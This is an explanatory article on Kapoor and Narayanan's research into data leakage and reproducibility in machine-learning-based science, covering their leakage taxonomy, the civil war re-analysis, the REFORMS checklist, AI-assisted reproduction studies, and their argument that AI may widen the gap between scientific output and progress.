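# Kapoor and Narayanan on leakage, reproducibility and whether AI speeds up science

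## What leakage is and how widely the survey found it

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton University who study the limits of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Since 2022 they have argued that a common error called leakage has made machine-learning results in many sciences look better than they are. They have proposed checklists to guard against it. Since 2025 they have also argued that AI could slow science even while it raises the output of individual scientists.

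The work grew out of Limits to Prediction, a graduate seminar that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik in autumn 2020. Kapoor took it as a student. Several political scientists had claimed near-perfect accuracy in predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan found that those scores resulted from leakage, and they looked for the same error in other fields. They released the results as a preprint in July 2022, and the journal *Patterns* published a revised version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, in August 2023.

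A researcher who builds a predictive model normally divides the data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which the researcher holds back to measure how well the model predicts. The test score estimates the model's performance on future cases, such as new patients, but it is reliable only if nothing about the test cases influenced the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not hold in the population the scientific claim is about, so leakage usually inflates measured accuracy. They focus on ML-based science, which uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They set aside commercial products and prediction contests, where the safeguards differ. Contest organisers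 withhold the test data from entrants until the end, and a company can try a model on a small scale before relying on it. A scientist usually has the whole dataset while building the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan call research reproducible if its code and data are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly. Computational reproducibility is narrower, requiring only that the original code and data reproduce the published numbers. In an appendix to the preprint, they reject this narrower standard because a program with a bug would pass it. To decide what counts as an error, they rely on consensus among machine-learning researchers, as found in textbooks, and make their own arguments where necessary.

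### The eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from failing to keep the training and test sets apart, one from inputs the model should not have, and three from a test set that does not represent the cases the claim is about.

| Source of the problem | Type | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clean separation of training and test sets | No test set | A team reports accuracy on the same patients the model learned from |
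| | Preprocessing on both sets together | A team fills in missing values using averages that include the test rows |
| | Feature selection on both sets together | A team picks the genes that best track a disease across all patients, and only then splits the data |
| | Duplicates | The same X-ray sits in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Inputs that give away the outcome | A model uses blood-pressure drugs to predict hypertension |
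| Test set not from the distribution of interest | Temporal leakage | A model that learned from 2015 data "forecasts" events of 2010 |
| | Non-independence | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets, though the claim is about new patients |
| | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

The hypertension example comes from a published study. Predicting hypertension is trivial if the model's inputs include whether a patient takes drugs for high blood pressure, and that information would not exist for a new patient. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide illegitimate features into subtypes, because only someone who knows the field can judge which features are legitimate.

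Whether dependence between the training and test sets counts as leakage depends on what the paper claims. Images of the same patient can appear in both sets if the claim is about that same group of patients. Dependence can also be hard to identify. Proteins from one family resemble each other, for instance, and in many tasks nobody knows in advance which cases depend on each other.

### A worked example

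Suppose a researcher has data on 1,000 patients, 950 without a disease and 50 with it. Many algorithms learn poorly from such an unbalanced sample, so the researcher replaces each positive case with 19 identical copies. That gives 950 positive rows and 1,900 rows in total. The researcher then randomly assigns 80% of the rows to the training set and 20% to the test set.

Each positive row in the test set has 18 duplicates, and it lacks a duplicate in the training set only if all 18 also landed in the test set. The probability of that is about 0.2 to the power 18, or roughly one in four trillion. A model that only memorises could therefore output "positive" for any row identical to a positive training row and "negative" for everything else. It would correctly classify practically all of the 380 test rows, about 190 of which are positive, without containing any general pattern that would help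 with a new patient.

If the researcher splits the data first and then makes copies only within the training set, the test set holds 200 patients, about 10 of them positive. None of those 10 has a copy in the training set (assuming the original 50 all differ), and the same model finds none of them. Its accuracy is still about 95%, because it labels every patient healthy and most of them are. A better measure here is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Splitting first lowers the AUC from almost 1 to 0.5.

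### How much leakage inflates real results

Real models both memorise and generalise, so the gap is usually smaller in practice. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured it.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran leaky and clean versions of the same analyses on up to 2,047 tabular datasets. Oversampling, the error in the worked example, raised AUC by 0.247 on samples of 50 rows and by 0.069 on samples of 2,000. Copies of test rows in the training data inflated scores far more for decision trees, which can fit every individual case, than for logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Rescaling the inputs using the whole dataset made almost no difference.

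In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) found a similar pattern across 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Selecting features on the full data added 1.93 percentage points of AUC on average, and duplicates added 1.52. The largest effect, 2.42 points, came from target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome in that category. If the average includes test cases, the model's inputs contain information about their outcomes. Rescaling and filling in missing values with medians had no measurable effect. The effects varied widely between datasets. Target encoding added 9.79 points on one and nothing on another, where the model without leakage was already nearly perfect.

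These results make the taxonomy a poor guide to how severe a leak is. Kapoor and Narayanan put imputation (filling in missing values) and oversampling in the same category, but the measured effects of the two differ greatly. Leakage through imputation isn't always harmless, though. It mattered a great deal in one of the civil war papers, where more than 95% of the test values were missing.

Roth also measured the effect of trying several models on the test set and reporting the best. The eight types don't include this practice by name, although it breaks the separation of training and test sets. Picking the best of ten models raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and the score rose in 92% of datasets. The average gain probably overstates the leakage, because Roth's clean comparison picked a model at random, so some of the gain came from choosing a better model. Consistent with this, the gain was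 still 0.039 on samples of 10,000 rows, where luck should have little effect.

The most dramatic case comes from medical imaging. According to *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, Yagis and colleagues tested models on one set of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when slices of the same person's brain could appear in both the training and test data, and 66% when each person's scans were kept in one or the other.

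*Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of brain tumour scans, is more modest but perhaps more telling, because it corrects its authors' own work. They found that leakage had inflated accuracy in their first submission by 3 to 8 percentage points, after earlier estimating less than half a point. Accuracy did not drop consistently on images that had no copy or patient in common with the training data, which is good evidence that leakage caused the drop on the others.

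Comparisons between papers are weaker evidence. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers that try to detect schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. The median best accuracy was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the data they used.

Inflated scores can also get into meta-analyses. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, examined a meta-analysis that had rated brain scans above clinical data for predicting patients' response to depression treatment. According to *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for catching leakage, they found that practices compatible with leakage were common enough to affect the conclusions.

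### The survey

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which other researchers had documented errors in their own fields, rather than checking hundreds of papers themselves. The *Patterns* paper lists 22 of these reviews, from 17 fields, and leakage appears in all of them. The reviews include a total of 294 affected papers.

The preprint gave a higher total, 329 papers from 20 reviews. Changes to the tables account for the whole difference. Kapoor and Narayanan cut the count for a review of COVID-19 imaging from 62 papers to 16 and the count for one on computer security from 30 to 22, and they added two neuroimaging reviews with 19 papers between them.

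In May 2024 they updated the list on the project's web page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. It now had 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The rates differ enormously from one review to the next:

| Field of the review | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology (2022 review) | 50 | 39 | 78% |
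| Computer security | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology (COVID-19) | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging (2021 review) | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Kapoor and Narayanan rightly call their count a lower bound. Different fields use different names for the same mistakes, so a search will miss some reviews. Most reviewers also read only the papers and not the code, which may contain more errors. In a blog post on the update, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they call the total of about 650 a "vast underestimate". They also note that most of the 30 fields are medical, and suspect this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work.

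A lower bound on the number of bad papers doesn't give a rate, however. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that documented failures, so they would not have included a review that found nothing wrong. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, for example, rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, although its authors relied only on the methods each paper described and say they cannot rule out subtler leaks. People who write critical reviews presumably also tend to choose literatures they already distrust.

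This matters because *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a June 2025 letter to two US senators, draws a larger conclusion from the survey. It says that in many cases most of the papers surveyed were affected, and so raises the "possibility" that in many fields most research done with AI is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the point in *Could AI slow science?* almost word for word.

The May 2024 table allows a rough check. For 20 of the 41 reviews, it gives both the number of papers examined and the number with errors. In 11 of those 20, more than half the papers had errors. Across all 20, 560 of 1,014 papers were affected (55%), or 48% without the one large review in law. The premise that reviews often find errors in a majority of papers is therefore accurate, but extending it to "many fields" is much less certain. Some reviews cover a narrow topic (one on satellite imaging looked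 at 17 papers), and one, on family relations, dates from 2001, long before the current wave of AI. The sentence is worded as a "possibility" and gives a reason to audit more fields, but it is not an estimate.

Even a confirmed case of leakage does not settle whether the scientific claim is true. Kapoor and Narayanan caution on their Princeton University project page that a reproducibility failure may mean only that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in narrower circumstances than originally stated. Narayanan adds that he has had several such failures in his own applied work.

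### Disputes over "crisis" and "leakage"

The preprint drew attention partly because of the word "crisis" in its title. Nature's *Could Machine Learning Fuel a Reproducibility Crisis in Science?* (2022) described the pair's definition of reproducibility as "wide". It is fair to object to that breadth, because many readers take "irreproducible" to mean that nobody can obtain the result again, whereas rerunning a leaky paper's shared code may give identical numbers every time. Another objection is that "crisis" suggests a known and high rate of failure across science, which the survey cannot establish.

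Kapoor and Narayanan defend the word on other grounds. They say the failures are systemic, because researchers have found the same errors in nearly every field they have checked systematically, and that no systemic remedy is in place. The claim about nearly every field has the same selection problem as the survey. The point about remedies is stronger, and genomics illustrates it well. Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that selecting genes on the full dataset badly distorts error estimates. Twenty years later, a review found that 23 of 41 genomics papers had selected features on the training and test sets together. When a field repeats a documented mistake for two decades, the problem goes beyond careless individuals. Remedies have begun to appear since the preprint, including Kapoor and Narayanan's REFORMS checklist and several automated detectors that Roth lists.

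The other dispute is over whether sampling bias counts as leakage. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that the literature has no formal definition of leakage, and informally defines it as a model learning from information that should not be available during training. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* describes it as test data reaching the training process through overlap, repeated testing or preprocessing. Under either definition, leaving borderline autism cases out of a study is a mistake but not leakage, because no test information reaches the model.

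Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. They include it because they say it has the same cause as the other types, a spurious correlation between inputs and outcome, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance. The shared effect is clear enough, but the shared cause fits some cases better than others. It fits models that detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays, which may pick up quirks of how that hospital makes its images. It fits less well when researchers drop the borderline autism cases, because this mainly makes the test easier.

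A stricter definition of leakage that excluded sampling bias would change the survey's results little. In the May 2024 table, sampling bias is the only error listed for one review, which covers three papers in ecology. Five other reviews, which account for 90 papers, list it alongside other errors. The stricter definition would therefore remove at least 3 and at most 93 of the 648 papers.

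## Re-analysis of the civil war studies, and the REFORMS checklist

Most of the reviewers who produced these counts read the papers without checking the code. For studies predicting civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan ran the published code, corrected the errors they found and measured how much of each result remained.

Some errors are visible in a paper's code but not in its text. Researchers may truthfully report that they filled in missing values and tested their model on held-out data. That description fits both a clean analysis, in which they split the data first, and a leaky one, in which they filled the gaps first. The two may differ only in the order of two lines of code. According to Princeton University's project page, nobody could have caught any of the civil war errors by reading the papers.

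### The civil war studies

These studies predict whether a civil war will occur in a given region and period, using inputs such as GDP, poverty rates and whether the country is a democracy. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, mainly to explain past wars. Several then reported near-perfect predictions from more complex models. These models included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and AdaBoost, which builds a sequence of simple models, each weighted towards the cases earlier ones got wrong.

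Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which only 12 focused on predicting civil war, evaluated their models on separate test data and came with complete code and data. They checked the text and code of all 12 and found errors in four, all published in top-ten political science and international relations journals. These were the only four of the 12 to report that complex models beat logistic regression.

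Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) imputed the missing values in the training and test data together, which can cause leakage. For example, a test row for a country and year may have no GDP figure. An imputation program estimates the figure from similar rows, including training rows, and some programs use the outcome column to decide which rows are similar. If a war broke out that year, such a program fills in a GDP typical of war years, and the model can infer the war from the imputed figure. The leakage gets worse as the share of missing data grows.

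Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) incorrectly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. Splitting such a dataset afterwards doesn't remove the leak, because the filled-in values draw on rows from both the training and test sets. Wang's article was a published comment on Muchlinski and colleagues' paper, so even a specialist re-examining the same comparison didn't avoid the problem.

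Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake. They included proxies for the outcome in their models' inputs, which is like predicting hypertension from a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs.

After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In Wang's paper, the complex model's lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. It had seemed to rank a war above a non-war in 14 more of every 100 random pairs than logistic regression did, but the real advantage was about one pair. The comparison was not biased against the complex models, because political scientists had designed the regressions to explain past wars and had not optimised them for prediction. Leakage inflated the regressions' scores too, but complex models fit spurious patterns more easily, as Roth later found for decision trees.

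If the errors had been spread at random, the chance that the four affected papers out of 12 would be exactly those four was 1 in 495. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because two of the papers had the same kind of error, so the errors weren't independent. But the mechanism is obvious, since a leak that favours complex models produces the kind of result these four papers reported. A large margin over a simple model is therefore a reason to check the code.

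Kapoor and Narayanan also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models. They illustrate the problem with Blair and Sambanis (2020), a paper in which they found no leakage. Blair and Sambanis proposed a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate and reported that it outperformed the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.85. Their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. AUC is in effect an average over those 11 cases, so moving a single war from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the score by about 0.09.

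Kapoor and Narayanan repeatedly resampled the test data and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. They also compared the model with four baselines and found no significant advantage over any of them (p-values from 0.14 to 0.34). With 11 wars, a test could easily miss a moderate but real advantage, so this result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

Four of the criticised authors, Robert Blair, Aaron Kaufman, David Muchlinski and Yu Wang, responded to drafts of the re-analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan thank them for "quick and helpful responses", but it is unclear from this whether the four accepted the corrections.

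One subfield is not enough to estimate an error rate for science as a whole. Civil wars are rare and the data on them are patchy, which makes leakage easier to commit and more damaging. Kapoor and Narayanan could also check only studies whose authors had shared their code and data, and those authors may be more careful than the rest.

The finding that simple models do about as well as complex ones probably applies beyond civil war prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan point to similar results for predicting children's life outcomes and criminal reoffending, and their survey includes a 2019 review that found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction. These are all predictions about people or societies, and Kapoor and Narayanan also cite work showing that other fields do gain from machine learning. They limit their own conclusion to civil war prediction.

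### Model info sheets

Kapoor and Narayanan's first remedy was the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that researchers can publish alongside a paper. Researchers use it to argue explicitly that their model is free of leakage. They explain why the test set had no contact with the training data during preprocessing, modelling or evaluation. They also explain why each input is legitimate for the claim, although one argument can cover a group of inputs, such as a person's location history. Finally, they argue that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan say most papers contain none of these arguments, though some partly address the first by reporting performance on held-out data.

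The form is meant to suit peer review, where reviewers rarely have time to run code and journals often don't require authors to disclose it during review. A written statement that the authors split the data before imputing missing values takes seconds to read and gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the form has limits. Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and wrong answers may give reviewers false confidence. Subtle leaks may go unnoticed in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning. The form also doesn't cover errors other than leakage.

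Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four flawed civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak. That is weak evidence, because they already knew where the leaks were. A proper test would give the form to authors or reviewers who did not know.

### The REFORMS checklist

REFORMS covers much more than leakage. It followed a workshop on the reproducibility crisis, and according to Princeton University's *REFORMS* site, most of its 19 authors had spoken at the workshop or helped organise it. Their fields include computer science, mathematics, sociology and health research.

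Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) describe in *REFORMS* how they agreed on the checklist. They started from the usual steps of a machine-learning project and from three existing checklists, one for a machine-learning conference and two for medical research. After an online discussion, they edited the list together, removed items that would apply to few studies, and each flagged unclear wording. The consensus is among 19 people, most of whom had been active in a workshop on the problem. They published the final version in *Science Advances* in 2024.

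The 32 items fall into eight modules:

| Module | Items | Example of what authors report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study goals | 3 | The population the scientific claim is about |
| Computational reproducibility | 5 | A script that produces every result in the paper |
| Data quality | 7 | The percentage of missing data |
| Data preprocessing | 3 | Which samples they excluded, and why |
| Modelling | 6 | Why the baselines in a comparison are appropriate |
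| Data leakage | 3 | How they handled duplicates shared by the training and test sets |
| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Confidence intervals, and how they calculated them |
| Generalisability and limitations | 2 | Contexts in which they do not expect the findings to hold |

Only three items deal with leakage directly, so the model info sheet is the more thorough check for it. The other items address weaknesses that a leak-free paper can still have, such as the missing uncertainty estimates in nine of the civil war papers. Some items also help against leakage indirectly. For example, authors describe every transformation between the raw data and the model, preferably in a flow chart, which could show whether they imputed missing values before splitting the data.

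Authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a study. Kapoor and colleagues expect the checklist to be less useful for searches through huge numbers of possibilities, such as those for new materials, and for results that researchers can easily verify in the lab. They suggest that journals require a completed checklist with each submission. Some journals already use similar checklists, though usually for a single discipline.

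Kapoor and colleagues mainly offer evidence that checklists improve disclosure. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. The organisers introduced a checklist the next year, and the share rose to over 75%, although sharing remained optional. This compares two successive years, so a general trend towards openness may explain part of the rise. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a systematic review that links a checklist to better reporting in preclinical biomedical research. Better reporting makes leakage easier to catch, but neither result measures whether fewer papers contain it.

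There is a good case for requiring authors to share their materials at publication instead of trusting them to do so later. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request. For 1,669 of these papers (93%), the authors did not share the data.

A newer disclosure problem is that journals ask whether researchers used AI in their work but not which choices it shaped, as Trattner (2026) points out in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work.

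### Automated re-running

Checking code by hand is slow. The editors of a special issue on predicting children's life outcomes spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers, and succeeded with seven. AI agents, which can install software, run programs and fix errors, could make this much faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan helped build an early test of that ability, *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the easiest of three levels, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the hardest, it receives the code and a file of instructions, and must install the software and work out how to run the analysis. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. The best agent, running on a 2024 OpenAI model, passed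 60% of tasks at the easiest level and 21% at the hardest.

Those papers were relatively easy cases, because Siegel and colleagues chose ones whose code ran in under 45 minutes and whose results they had already reproduced. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also notes this selection bias.

Agents have improved a great deal since 2024. Claude Code and Codex reproduced a large share of social science findings, at considerably higher rates than earlier agents. Access to the published paper helped them slightly but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. An automated workflow in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) succeeded on 87% of 92 studies, and the failures came from incomplete files rather than unstable computation.

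Re-running code doesn't detect leakage by itself. Siegel and colleagues say explicitly that they test whether agents can reproduce the code's output, not whether the paper's results are correct. Automation reduces the work of getting the code to run, but a person or an AI system still has to examine what the code does, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for the civil war papers.

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied automation on a much larger scale. Their workflow uses a large language model to re-run the code and data that accompany articles in five top economics journals. Across 4,452 of these replication packages, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which develops such models.)

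A discrepancy here is a mismatch between the workflow's calculations and the published findings. The count covers appendices as well as main results, and the study's headline figures do not show how many articles' conclusions change. Schwartz and colleagues say the workflow does not aim to evaluate articles.

A large share of articles can be flagged even if each contains few errors. Suppose an article reports 100 numbers and each independently has a 1.5% chance of a mismatch. The chance of at least one mismatch is then 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%.

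Schwartz and colleagues also found that in 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This may be less serious than it sounds, because an estimate close to zero can double without changing the conclusion.

Checks by human researchers give a milder picture. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports that a large team re-ran 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals and found coding errors in about 25% of them, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. But a later article, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, also on 110 papers, reports that more than 85% of claims were computationally reproducible. In robustness checks, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same sign.

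Another audit suggests that few flagged issues are serious errors. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on 100 papers that top economics journals had recently accepted. AI models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and humans briefly checked for serious errors. Only one paper in ten contained a grave error.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that the share of known types of error that AI checkers caught in policy evaluation papers rose from around 30% to 99% in 18 months. Each test paper contained one error, and the 99% figure doesn't account for false alarms. A high score on policy evaluations also doesn't establish that the same checkers would spot leakage.

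False alarms can take up the time of experts, who have to correct them, as Durrett (2026) shows in *In defense of astrophysics*. An AI-led audit had checked 659 published astrophysics papers in detail and reported 872 major errors. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the claims about papers Torrey knew. One alleged error was a statement that simulations matched observations, which Torrey considered perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 were the AI's own mistakes, though Torrey looked at only a handful of cases, too few to give an error rate for the audit.

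## The argument that AI could slow science, and the field-wide evidence

Leakage and other errors in individual papers are one part of a broader argument that Narayanan and Kapoor began to make in 2025. In April they published a comment in *Nature*, *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* (2025), in which they warned that AI could do more harm than good without protocols to catch errors. In July they extended the argument to science as a whole in *Could AI slow science?*

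Narayanan and Kapoor start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed on the measures they consider. They compare speeding up production with AI to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth.

### How AI could widen the gap

AI could slow science by crowding fields with papers. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. Chu and Evans, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, argue that when a field publishes more, readers fall back on papers that are already famous and are less likely to notice new ideas. Hiring committees that count publications also discourage risky projects, which may yield a single paper after years of work. If AI makes papers easier to produce, both problems get worse.

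This mechanism matters only if overproduction is slowing science. The rival explanation for the slowdown is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can explain only part of the slowdowns within fields, because better tools and new fields, such as molecular biology, keep allowing scientists to study new questions. They argue that three further mechanisms would apply whatever the cause of the slowdown.

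The first of these is faulty software. Most uses of AI in research amount to software development, and scientists rarely follow practices routine in industry, such as automated testing. Even simple tools cause errors. A 2016 study found spreadsheet errors in one in five genetics papers, partly because Excel had converted gene names into dates. Companies lose customers when they ship buggy software, but few people gain from correcting a flawed paper, so scientists adopt AI faster than they learn to check it. The survey's 648 flawed papers are Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence here. They also say AI could help find errors, and the AI checkers for economics papers have improved a great deal since.

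They also worry that accurate predictions could keep a wrong theory in use. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe corrected their predictions by adding epicycles, small circles on top of a planet's main orbit. The predictions were very good, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making them even more accurate would not have led anyone to put the Sun at the centre. AI models could likewise keep wrong theories in use in other fields by making accurate predictions.

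An experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that accurate prediction is possible without understanding. They trained a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well, but the law of gravity implied by its predictions changed with the subset of data the researchers examined, according to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*.

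The history is more complicated than the analogy suggests. Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, also used epicycles. Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses because his best circular model of Mars missed the observed positions by about eight minutes of arc, roughly a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. In that case, a demand for more accuracy led to the better theory. A very accurate AI model could likewise help theorists by showing how much of a phenomenon their equations miss.

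The last mechanism is a lack of human understanding. The mathematician William Thurston described how other mathematicians left the theory of foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) after he proved its main theorems. He thought interesting questions remained, but his proofs were hard for newcomers to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems rather than for explaining them. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could do the same to many fields by supplying answers nobody understands.

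The example is one anecdote, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that pure mathematics is an extreme case because understanding is its goal. A weather forecast is useful even if nobody can explain it. They place most fields in between, since a field also needs people who can train newcomers, correct mistakes and come up with new problems.

### The forecast

On 16 July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI is "likely to worsen the gap" between production and progress. They added that this may not hold in every field and is not a foregone conclusion, and that they expect scientific norms to catch up in the long run. Two weeks earlier, in their Princeton University letter to two US senators, they had written more cautiously that AI "could widen this gap".

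The gap could widen as forecast even if AI sped up science, contrary to the fear in the essay's title. For example, if AI multiplied the number of papers by ten and doubled the rate of important discoveries, the gap would widen while science moved twice as fast.

Evidence against the forecast would therefore have to show that progress is keeping pace with the number of papers. A more modest finding, such as a sustained rise in major discoveries across several fields that use AI heavily, could count against the title's claim. If studies found that topics broaden or errors become rarer after researchers adopt AI, that would count against particular mechanisms. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can identify true progress only in retrospect, so a decisive test within a few years is unlikely.

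### Is progress slowing?

Much of the argument depends on the claim that progress was already flat or slowing before AI spread. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Park, Leahey and Funk, who scored about 45 million papers on how "disruptive" they were. A paper scores high if later work cites it without also citing the older papers it drew on, which suggests that the paper replaced them.

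Suppose ten later papers cite a given paper, its sources or both. Six cite only the paper (+1 each), two cite both (−1 each) and two cite only the sources (0). The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Park and colleagues found that average scores fell steeply over the decades.

Missing reference lists can seriously distort the measure. If the database has none for the paper in this example, all eight papers that cite it count as +1, the other two drop out, and the score jumps to 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reported decline to a falling share of such records. Narayanan and Kapoor found Park and colleagues' reply to their critics broadly convincing, but still call the finding of a decline preliminary. They also note that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, does not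 count as disruptive by this measure. Even if Park and colleagues are right, the number of disruptive papers has stayed roughly constant, and only their share of a growing total has fallen.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) measure research productivity without using citations. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by output per researcher. If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises, output per researcher must be falling. They found this pattern in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

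This is good evidence that progress takes more research effort than it used to, but chip density kept doubling. Bloom and colleagues also measure progress as percentage growth, and a steady percentage means a larger absolute gain each year.

Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the vast growth in funding and staff. But the number of Nobel prizes is fixed, so a comparison of winners could easily miss an increase in the number of great discoveries per decade, even if that number had tripled.

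Another statistic Narayanan and Kapoor cite has the same limit. Matt Clancy found that the share of prizewinning discoveries published in the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. The drop could mean fewer recent breakthroughs, or a longer queue of people who deserve a prize.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept these limits. They call the decline in progress relative to inputs "very clear" but say it is less clear what is happening to progress overall. The evidence supports the first claim well, but it doesn't establish that science as a whole has slowed.

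### What happens when scientists use AI

The largest study so far of AI's effects is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts.

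Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted papers as a group covered a narrower range of topics. On a map of topics, samples of AI papers spanned 4.63% less than samples of other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers follow up the same popular results without building on one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

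The career figures probably exaggerate AI's effect. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI-assisted paper, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total. If they were spread at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of at least one, and a scientist with ten would have a 7% chance. The "AI" group would be more prolific even if AI did nothing. The advantage persists among scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. The estimates have also changed a lot between versions of the study. In their letter to the senators, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an earlier version, in which AI users published 67% more papers and became leaders four years sooner.

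The 4.63% narrowing is a modest difference between two groups of papers, one of them tiny, and does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Some of it may come from shared vocabulary, since software that compares abstracts will rate papers as similar if they all mention neural networks. A single AI paper also led to a 3.46% wider range of follow-on work than other papers did. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data predate large language models, and they call their results for the period since then preliminary.

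James Evans, a co-author of the study, nevertheless finds the pattern troubling. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) that science is narrowing around what AI tools can do. If he is right, individual scientists benefit from using AI tools and have no reason to stop, even though this leaves everyone with fewer new questions.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked at the newer tools in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, a *Science* study of 2.1 million preprints. Authors who began drafting papers with language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Complex prose had been a sign of quality in papers written without AI, but AI-assisted papers with more complex prose were less likely to reach a journal.

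So reviewers have lost a rough way of spotting good work just as they have more to read, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well. But scientists who used language models also cited a more diverse range of work, including newer and less-cited papers. That does not fit the argument well, because the crowding mechanism predicts more attention to famous papers. Both results are correlations, and Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer AI use from the text.

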